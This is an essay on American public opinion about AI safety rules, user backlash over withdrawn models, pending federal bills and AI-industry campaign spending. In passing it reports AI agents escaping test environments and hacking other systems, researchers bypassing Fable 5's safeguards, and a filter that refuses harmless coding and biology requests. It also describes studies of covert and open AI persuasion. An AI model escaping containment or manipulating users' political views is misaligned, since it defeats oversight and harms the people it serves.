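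The Rutgers survey gives little sign that using AI changes people's opinions by teaching them what it can do. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right, and the average for everyone was 48%. Yet 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Daily users may be more confident in their opinions about AI rules without being better informed about the risks.

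An AI assistant could also argue its maker's case to users. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested covert persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up. Opinion moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. Opinions on AI rules may be easier to shift, since people have had less time to form them. Still, a company that wanted to turn its users against a rule would probably do better arguing openly, as Uber and TikTok did.

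### Where heavy users differ more

Some surveys find a much sharper divide. Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults in May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum whose gala sponsors include Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. It asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation, an AI company's chief executive or their own member of Congress. Adults overall preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure, but those who used AI several times a day preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%, according to the network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026).

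This could matter in a dispute over a particular rule. The heaviest users might believe a chief executive who said the rule would ruin their assistant, even if politicians disagreed. But the question doesn't measure how much regulation people want, since someone can think an AI executive understands the technology better than a politician does and still want strict rules. Respondents also couldn't choose independent scientists, whom 54% of the public trusted at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, compared with 36% for Congress.

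The poll's heaviest users also made up only 18% of adults, a much smaller group than Annenberg's, and they gave unusually favourable answers on other subjects. Two-thirds supported a data centre in their area, compared with 17% of Annenberg's heavy users. People who use AI all day may be that enthusiastic, but online polls can also attract respondents who rush through and agree with every statement, and they would look like heavy users who approve of everything.

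Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024 about AI systems that might one day have experiences of their own, such as pleasure or pain. People who used generative AI more often were more supportive of developing such systems, more opposed to banning or discouraging them, and less likely to think they would be more dangerous than other AI. These associations held after the researchers controlled for age, gender, religion and political leanings, but they did not control for earlier enthusiasm about technology.

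Dreksler and colleagues found that heavier users were more likely to oppose a ban, but they don't report a similar link between use and opposing immediate regulation. Among Americans as a whole, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems now, while only 31% wanted a ban. Each person answered a random half of the statements, leaving about 360 answers to each, so the study could have missed a modest link between use and opinions about regulation. Even so, the results fit the contrast between TikTok and AI regulation in general, in which users object more to stopping a technology than to putting conditions on it.

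### Support for safety when it costs something

Supporting safety is easy when it requires giving nothing up, so a better poll question includes a tradeoff. In a September 2026 poll of 1,202 adults, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The poll also offered four options for the pace of AI development. Some 30% of people wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

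Support for a halt depends heavily on what other options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of Americans favoured an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. That is about twice the share who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll a year later. The questions differed in wording as well as date, but many people who support a pause when asked only about that would probably choose a slowdown if it were offered. The first figure therefore likely overstates support for a halt.

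Support for slower development is much more consistent. About two-thirds of people in Pew's survey thought AI was advancing too fast, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from October, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered, though the institute campaigns for such standards and chose the alternatives.

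Opponents of AI rules warn most often about falling behind China. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China. It isn't clear which they would choose if they couldn't have both (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Fox News had asked registered voters to make roughly that choice in December 2025. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

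Lundgren and Tallberg used a more demanding method, a conjoint experiment, in their seven-country survey. They showed people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war, and asked which they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from AI's harms or to strengthen innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features at random, they could work out how much each affected people's choices.

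Safety mattered most. People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. This means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. But in roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so a safety proposal could only beat another safety proposal. If p is the share of people who chose safety when the two aims differed, then

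(0.43 × 0.50) + (0.57 × p) = 0.56

which makes p about 61%. A clear majority chose safety, but a smaller one than the 81% who put it before innovation in Quinnipiac's poll. Countries differed too. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Some people also answered carelessly, which pushes any result towards an even split, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher than 61%.

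The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky and unpredictable. If months of trouble-free use made AI seem less risky, users might care less about safety rules even if they still supported regulation in principle. Annenberg's heavy users expected less harm to the country than other people did, but just as much harm to jobs and privacy, which suggests that use would make only some of AI's risks seem smaller.

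In all these questions, the downside of regulation falls on companies or the country. Slower development would hurt users too, but they may not miss a model they have never tried. Users would find it harder to support a safety rule that added $5 a month to the price of an assistant or removed a feature they already used. In Reynolds and colleagues' experiment, support for raising snack prices was 21 points lower than support for a warning label. If support for AI safety standards fell by the same amount once users expected to pay for them, it would drop from 86% to 65%. The drop could be larger for AI, because most people who use AI assistants pay nothing for them, while people who buy snacks already pay.

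## Which AI safety rules would users notice?

Few of the AI rules before lawmakers would add $5 a month to anyone's bill. Most would impose duties on a handful of developers, and someone who uses a free chatbot to rewrite emails would probably learn about them from the news. Others could delay a model's release or force a developer to withdraw it. Users would most often notice rules on how AI is used, such as age checks and limits on what an assistant may do. Congress had passed none of the main federal bills by early December 2026, so their details could still change.

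### Duties on developers

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois already have laws on the most capable AI models, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Writing one takes staff time but doesn't change an AI assistant's answers.

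Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's summary (2026) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The definition doesn't cover a firm that only builds an app on someone else's model. According to the think tank FAI, the original bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's revised version, released in November, sets a federal minimum instead, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

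The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican and two Democratic backers, goes further. Its sponsors' outline, in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes incident reports and civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the three main federal bills, notes that the act would also put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months.

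AI companies have accepted some similar duties voluntarily. Six signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

None of this has to affect users if the testing happens while a company is already preparing a launch. If testers find a problem, the company may release the model later or make it refuse more requests, but most users will assume that was the company's own decision.

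Liability could affect users more. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, might break into a supplier's website while looking for a price. A developer that must pay for such accidents has a reason to make its agents ask permission more often. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day and has to approve each one twice would be interrupted 40 times a day, far more often than the seat-belt interlock interrupted drivers.

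### Approval, blocking and waiting

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. It would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves.

Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes an order that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a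 government preview before their wider release in July. Users saw only the launch date and couldn't tell whether the preview had delayed it.

All three federal bills would also let the government block dangerous models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would do the same but override state AI laws. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own draft would allow blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government would rarely block anything with a threshold that high.

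Another bill, which Rep. Lieu introduced in July with a Republican colleague, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Lieu cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported this. The rule is easy to support because a shutdown switch doesn't affect users until somebody uses it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Users would notice a recall far more than a late launch,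 because Europeans would lose a model they were using, while Americans kept it.

Other proposals would slow the development of new models. The SAFE AI draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The limits could also cover inputs, such as computing power.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Under his speed limit, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may lengthen over time, according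 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The waiting period applies to work inside the company, so users could have the stronger model in the meantime. What they would lose is some later progress. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days, and the wait adds its full length to each cycle. The number of new generations in two years would be

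- with no wait, 730 ÷ 180 ≈ 4.1
- with 14 days, 730 ÷ 194 ≈ 3.8
- with 60 days, 730 ÷ 240 ≈ 3.0
- with 90 days, 730 ÷ 270 ≈ 2.7

After two years, users would be at most about one and a half generations behind. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could do other useful work while waiting. But if AI shortened the normal cycle to 90 days, a 90-day wait would halve the pace of progress. The rule is meant for that situation, and even then users wouldn't see the models they were missing.

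### Age checks and refusals

Rules on use are much easier to notice. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. In June, Sen. Schiff (2026) and the Republican senator John Curtis proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set standards to protect children from harmful content and emotional dependence on chatbots. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

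A company that applies different rules to children has to work out which users are children. OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026, and adults whom it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie. Wrongly restricting even 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would affect 8 million people. Many of them would be annoyed, and they could switch to an assistant that doesn't check ages.

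The table summarises what each type of rule would probably mean for someone using a free assistant.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Likely cost to user | Visibility | Could another model fill in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, incident reports | Law in three states; federal bills pending | Almost none | Very low | No need |
| Outside tests, evaluators in companies | Partly voluntary; federal bills pending | A later launch at worst | Low | Yes, the current one |
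| Liability for agents' accidents | SAFE AI Act draft | More interruptions, fewer tasks | High for agents | Not easily, if all developers are liable |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act pending | A later launch | Low | Yes |
| Blocking or recall | EU power in force; federal bills pending | Loss of a model, perhaps one in use | Very high after release | Usually an older or rival one |
| Growth limits, waiting periods | SAFE AI Act draft; Amodei's proposal | Slower improvement | Very low | No, if all developers must wait |
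| Age checks, refusals | Some state law and company policy; federal bill pending | Delays, mistakes, missing features | High | Often, with looser limits |

### When the government took away Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it and the less restricted Mythos 5 under export controls, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

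*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model, although Italy had done much the same within its own borders in 2023. Users kept access to Anthropic's older Claude models. Only paid plans included Fable 5, so people with free accounts probably lost nothing. Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had just upgraded, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026).

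Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that the filter stopped the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. An older model, Opus 4.8, answered the requests the filter blocked. Some users soon complained that Fable had got worse and wouldn't answer basic biology questions.

Other complaints were about Anthropic's own decisions, not the government's. The company planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to pay-as-you-go credits in July, but after a backlash online it extended subscribers' access until 12 July, according to Android Authority (2026). In June it had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, and Fortune (2026) reported that it reversed this policy after researchers and developers objected within hours of the release.

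Users whose coding requests were blocked had reason to blame Anthropic, which ran the filter and had deliberately set it to refuse some harmless requests. They might not have known that one of Anthropic's filters was part of a deal with the government. Such confusion can keep users from getting angry at a safety rule, at least until a company tells them that the rule caused the nuisance, as Uber did with its de Blasio button.

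The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a weak test of how people react to losing an assistant. Users had it for only three days, hardly long enough to come to rely on it, and the model they had used the week before still worked.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, when Italians had been using ChatGPT for four months, their privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing their data. The regulator objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and no way to keep out children under 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, a form for refusing the use of personal data in training, and a button for users to confirm their age.

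Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a marked rise in the use of tools for getting around the block. They also found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

That figure of one half calls for caution because the effects were mixed in a later version of the study, which used data on more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Users may therefore feel a loss that doesn't show up in their work, or fail to notice one that does.

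The Italian regulator got most of what it asked for, and users regained access to ChatGPT within a month. The regulator was also an independent agency, the kind of body that Culpepper and Thelen expect to resist pressure from a company's users. But few Italians are likely to have relied heavily on ChatGPT for work by the spring of 2023. A four-week suspension now would interrupt far more people, many of whom use an assistant every day.

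### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users' angriest reaction to losing a model followed a decision by OpenAI in which no government was involved. On 7 August 2025 the company released GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users found warmer. They protested on social media under the slogan "Keep4o", and the next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

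On 29 January 2026, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o, announcing that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be at most about 800,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. About 20,000 people signed a petition to save the model, but OpenAI retired it on schedule.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the first protest. Some people had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had formed a bond with it as a companion. Lai found that taking away their choice turned private grievances into a shared campaign about users' rights. People who post about a model are likely to be more attached to it than most users, so the findings apply better to the protesters than to users in general.

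GPT-5 was free and better at most tasks, but it was no substitute for users who missed GPT-4o's personality, just as sugar was no substitute for saccharin for diabetics. These users were few, but they cared intensely. It would be hard to write a safety rule that didn't affect them, because they loved the same traits in GPT-4o that alarmed other people. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits claimed that the model's flattering, emotionally engaging manner had contributed to suicides or delusions.

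### Limits on other people's children

Restrictions on children's use have been easier to adopt. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles imposed a moratorium on all its students.

In a 2025 Pew survey, 74% of adults supported banning phones during class in middle and high schools, which may be the closest guide to how adults feel about school chatbot bans. As with Australia's age limit for social media, adults can support a school ban without giving anything up themselves. Students can open the same chatbot at home, which makes the bans less burdensome and probably less effective.

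### Agents, companions and the cost of leaving

Today's users may be a poor guide to how people will react to safety rules in a few years, because assistants are taking on more of people's lives. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can send email, browse the web and make purchases through accounts users connect. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half.

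That is under 3% of the two countries' population, and setting up an account doesn't mean depending on it. But losing an agent could be much worse than losing a chatbot, which leaves people to find answers elsewhere. Someone who loses an agent may have bills half paid and emails unanswered, and has to give a replacement access to every account and teach it their preferences again. A rule that suspended an agent without notice could do real harm, and the people it hurt would have good reason to complain.

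Emotional dependence affects fewer people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment to it, which would be roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, and those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers didn't control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it.

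Safety measures can badly upset people who use companion apps. In February 2023 Italy's regulator ordered Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data because of the risk to children and vulnerable people. That month the company removed erotic role-play worldwide. Some users said their partner had become a stranger, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

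Most people, though, can change assistants easily. A free account takes a minute to open, and many users already have a second one. Pew found in 2026 that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, about 25% used Gemini and about 50% used any chatbot, so at least 19% (44 + 25 − 50) used both ChatGPT and Gemini. That is nearly two in five chatbot users. If a regulator withdrew one of these assistants, these people could carry on with the other.

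When similar models remain available, withdrawing one affects users less but can also be pointless. Anthropic found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several older Anthropic models could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had identified. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 caused users little trouble but also did little to protect the public from that particular danger. A rule that covered every company would be harder to escape, so users would notice it more.

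People are even less likely to miss a model they have never had. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023, after Ireland's privacy regulator said the company had told it too little about the privacy risks. Europeans got Bard that July, nearly four months after Americans and Britons, and there was nothing like the GPT-4o protests during the wait. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos models too dangerous to release to the public and gave them only to selected partners. The backlashes that summer were over Fable 5, which people had already used.

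This argument is weaker when people know what they are waiting for. A company can publish a withheld model's test scores or warn of delayed cures. But a withheld model has no daily users, so the company would have to persuade people that they had lost something, whereas Uber's passengers could see for themselves when a car was late.

### Whether safety would end free assistants

Free users would notice if safety rules forced companies to start charging. The staff costs, at least, look too small to force that. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). If a company with 800 million users moved 100 employees, and each cost it $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million a year, or 12.5 cents per user.

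Computing costs far more. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $7 billion on it in 2024, including about $2 billion for running models for users. The $100 million would have been 1.4% of that $7 billion, and the share would be lower now because spending on computing has grown. A small developer would find the same staff much harder to afford, which is one reason the bills apply only to developers of very large models.

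Filters are a greater threat to free services because they add to the cost of every message. When Anthropic published its first system for blocking dangerous requests in early 2025, the filters raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7%. Applied to OpenAI's $2 billion, that increase would have been $474 million a year. Companies have a strong commercial reason to make safety cheaper, and just a year later Anthropic had cut the extra computing to about 1%, or $20 million on the same base.

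Delays may cost companies the most, since they lose sales while a finished model waits. The loss is greatest for a company that waits alone, because its customers can go to a rival, whereas if a law delayed every developer, people would keep paying for the models they already had. Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

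Companies also have milder options than closing their free services. They already give free users weaker models and lower limits, and in February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Higher costs would probably lead to more restrictions and advertising. Users would struggle to tell whether a safety rule was responsible. Anthropic moved Fable 5 to paid credits without a government order, and a company already planning to raise its prices could blame the regulator.

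## How public support for AI rules becomes law or fails to

People who are happy with AI products could weaken a safety rule by telling pollsters that they favour it and then forgetting about it. A politician gains little by pleasing these users, so the few people who strongly object may decide what happens to the rule.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business has more influence over rules when voters pay little attention to them. He studied the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters think about these rules, and managers usually got the ones they wanted. Politicians deferred to the managers' expertise, nobody lobbied as hard on the other side, and newspapers often adopted the managers' way of describing the issue. Business had a harder time getting its way on executive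 pay, which voters noticed and resented.

In his later work with Thelen on platform power, Culpepper argued that a company with loyal customers may want a public fight. The two theories are compatible if the effect of public attention depends on whose side the public would take. A company would then want attention when it expects its users' support and avoid it when it expects voters to side with the regulator.

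Opponents of AI regulation are outnumbered, so they would outweigh supporters at the polls only if they were much more likely to change their vote over the issue. In October 2026 Navigator Research found 66% of Americans in favour of more regulation and 12% in favour of less. On those figures, opponents would need to be more than 5.5 times as likely to switch as supporters (66 ÷ 12). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September poll, found a narrower gap, with 64% of likely voters saying the government needed to regulate AI and 26% preferring to leave it to the free market. On those figures, opponents would need to be about two and a half times as likely to switch.

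### How many voters care about AI

Navigator asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI. The share reached 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest rise that year for any issue in the poll. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose living costs, 44% the economy and 41% healthcare.

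In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold funds from them. The order suited lobbyists who wanted no constraints on the industry, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). Trump had little to fear from voters, because 93% of Americans left AI out of their top five issues. But well-organised opponents could defeat the industry even when most voters weren't involved. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, after state officials from both parties campaigned against it.

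Pollsters got very different answers when they asked whether AI affected people's votes in the November 2026 midterms. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) uses exit polls to argue the opposite, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the exact figure from NBC's exit poll.

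| What the poll asked | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|
| Top five issues for the president and Congress (Navigator, October) | 21% |
| The most important issue facing the country (NBC, October) | 3% |
| What drove your vote (Cygnal, after the election) | 1% |
| Whether it was a crucial or major factor in your vote (NBC exit poll) | 56% |

The exit poll named the issue for voters and let them call any number of issues a major factor, so 56% is probably far too high an estimate of the share of votes at stake. The 1% and 3% figures are too low because they leave out anyone who ranked AI second or third. Navigator's question falls between these extremes, and because Navigator has asked it several times, it is the best guide to the trend.

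Users also don't seem to stop paying attention to AI once it becomes familiar. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 91% of heavy users had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53% of non-users. Some of what they heard may have been about new features rather than politics, and the survey didn't measure how much priority they gave to regulating AI.

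### Campaign money in the midterms

Much of the industry's campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. It has received $125 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

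A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in that network and barred at least some of the money from being spent on elections. A researcher quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said the conflict mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

By Gage's count, groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million on candidates, less than the $44.4 million spent by groups that wanted safety rules or opposed the industry's political influence. But direct spending is only one source of political influence. Meta, for example, also funded super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, where state races get less attention.

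The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) noted that Lasher had been the favourite and that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat a prominent opponent, but the winner didn't want weaker rules either.

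The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive races that the network lost, in Montana and North Carolina. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

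The results are weak evidence that supporting the industry lost candidates votes, because Democrats did so well everywhere. The Democrats backed by Public First won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost despite promising AI safeguards. All 11 candidates opposed by two other groups lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had records favourable to AI. That figure means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

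A super PAC can also influence politicians it never spends money against. After New York, a legislator might reasonably worry about an $8 million campaign in her own district. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that industry-backed groups had also made AI more visible to voters, which a company relying on quiet politics would want to avoid.

### Advertisements that don't mention AI

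The campaign groups didn't ask voters to defend their chatbots. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that advertisements paid for with AI money often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future ultimately paid for one of these that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

The network's strategists probably would have mentioned AI if they had thought that enthusiasm for it would win votes. But they may also have left it out as a routine campaign tactic. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, the model for the AI groups, mostly avoided talking about cryptocurrency in its 2024 advertisements.

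The industry advertises its benefits to consumers elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI's first large brand campaign for ChatGPT showed people using it to cook dinner, get fit and plan a road trip. Meta ran television advertisements in which residents of Altoona, Iowa, described what a data centre had done for their town. In late 2025, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law. The Next Web (2026) describes that demand as remarkably consistent across the industry. None of these campaigns warned people that a safety rule would take away their AI assistant.

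Uber and TikTok used their apps to ask users to oppose regulation. No AI company is known to have done this inside its assistant to fight a safety rule, but the companies have enough users to generate many calls to Congress. Based on Pew's figures, about 120 million American adults use ChatGPT. If OpenAI showed them all a request and one in 1,000 called Congress, that would be 120,000 calls, or about 220 for every member. This would look like widespread opposition even though 99.9% of users had ignored the request.

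But such an appeal would be risky. Most users want more regulation, so the company would alert many people who might support the rule. It would also give legislators another example of a technology company using its influence over the public, as TikTok did. A company would have a better chance with a rule whose effects users had already noticed, such as one that made agents stop and ask permission.

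### Could an assistant persuade its users?

A company wouldn't need to put a button in its assistant if the assistant could change users' minds in conversation. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely moved opinion, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

AI systems can now openly persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that AI systems beat debate champions at changing minds and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially relevant to politics because they show that AI can persuade people to act, and lawmakers respond to voters who act. Nobody has shown that AI could as easily persuade people to call Congress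 about AI rules.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A company that trained its assistant to argue against a safety rule could therefore spread false claims about the rule, and journalists could check those claims.

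The effect on national opinion would depend on how many people had such a conversation. If a 21-point shift carried over to AI rules and lasted, and one adult in 20 talked to an assistant that argued against the rules, average support would fall by about one point (0.05 × 21). A ten-point fall would require nearly half of adults to have the conversation. Supporters of regulation can use chatbots too, and if both sides did, opinion might end up where it started.

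No published study seems to have systematically tested whether popular assistants lean for or against regulating AI. The closest evidence is about politics in general. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, David Rozado (2024) gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models, and most scored left of centre. Because Democrats support AI regulation more than Republicans do, a similar lean today might make assistants favour it. But companies have since replaced all those models, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may differ from its answers to someone asking about a bill.

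Companies can change a model's politics, but a crude change is easy to spot. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A slight slant in answers about AI bills would be much harder to detect. Researchers could look for one by asking many companies' assistants the same questions about these bills, and repeating the test when one came up for a vote.

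### Jobs, children and the data centre next door

Meanwhile, people have plenty of reasons to think like citizens rather than consumers about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 41% of employed adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Using AI doesn't seem to remove that fear. Among people who were working, about 42% of heavy users and 46% of non-users were worried, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

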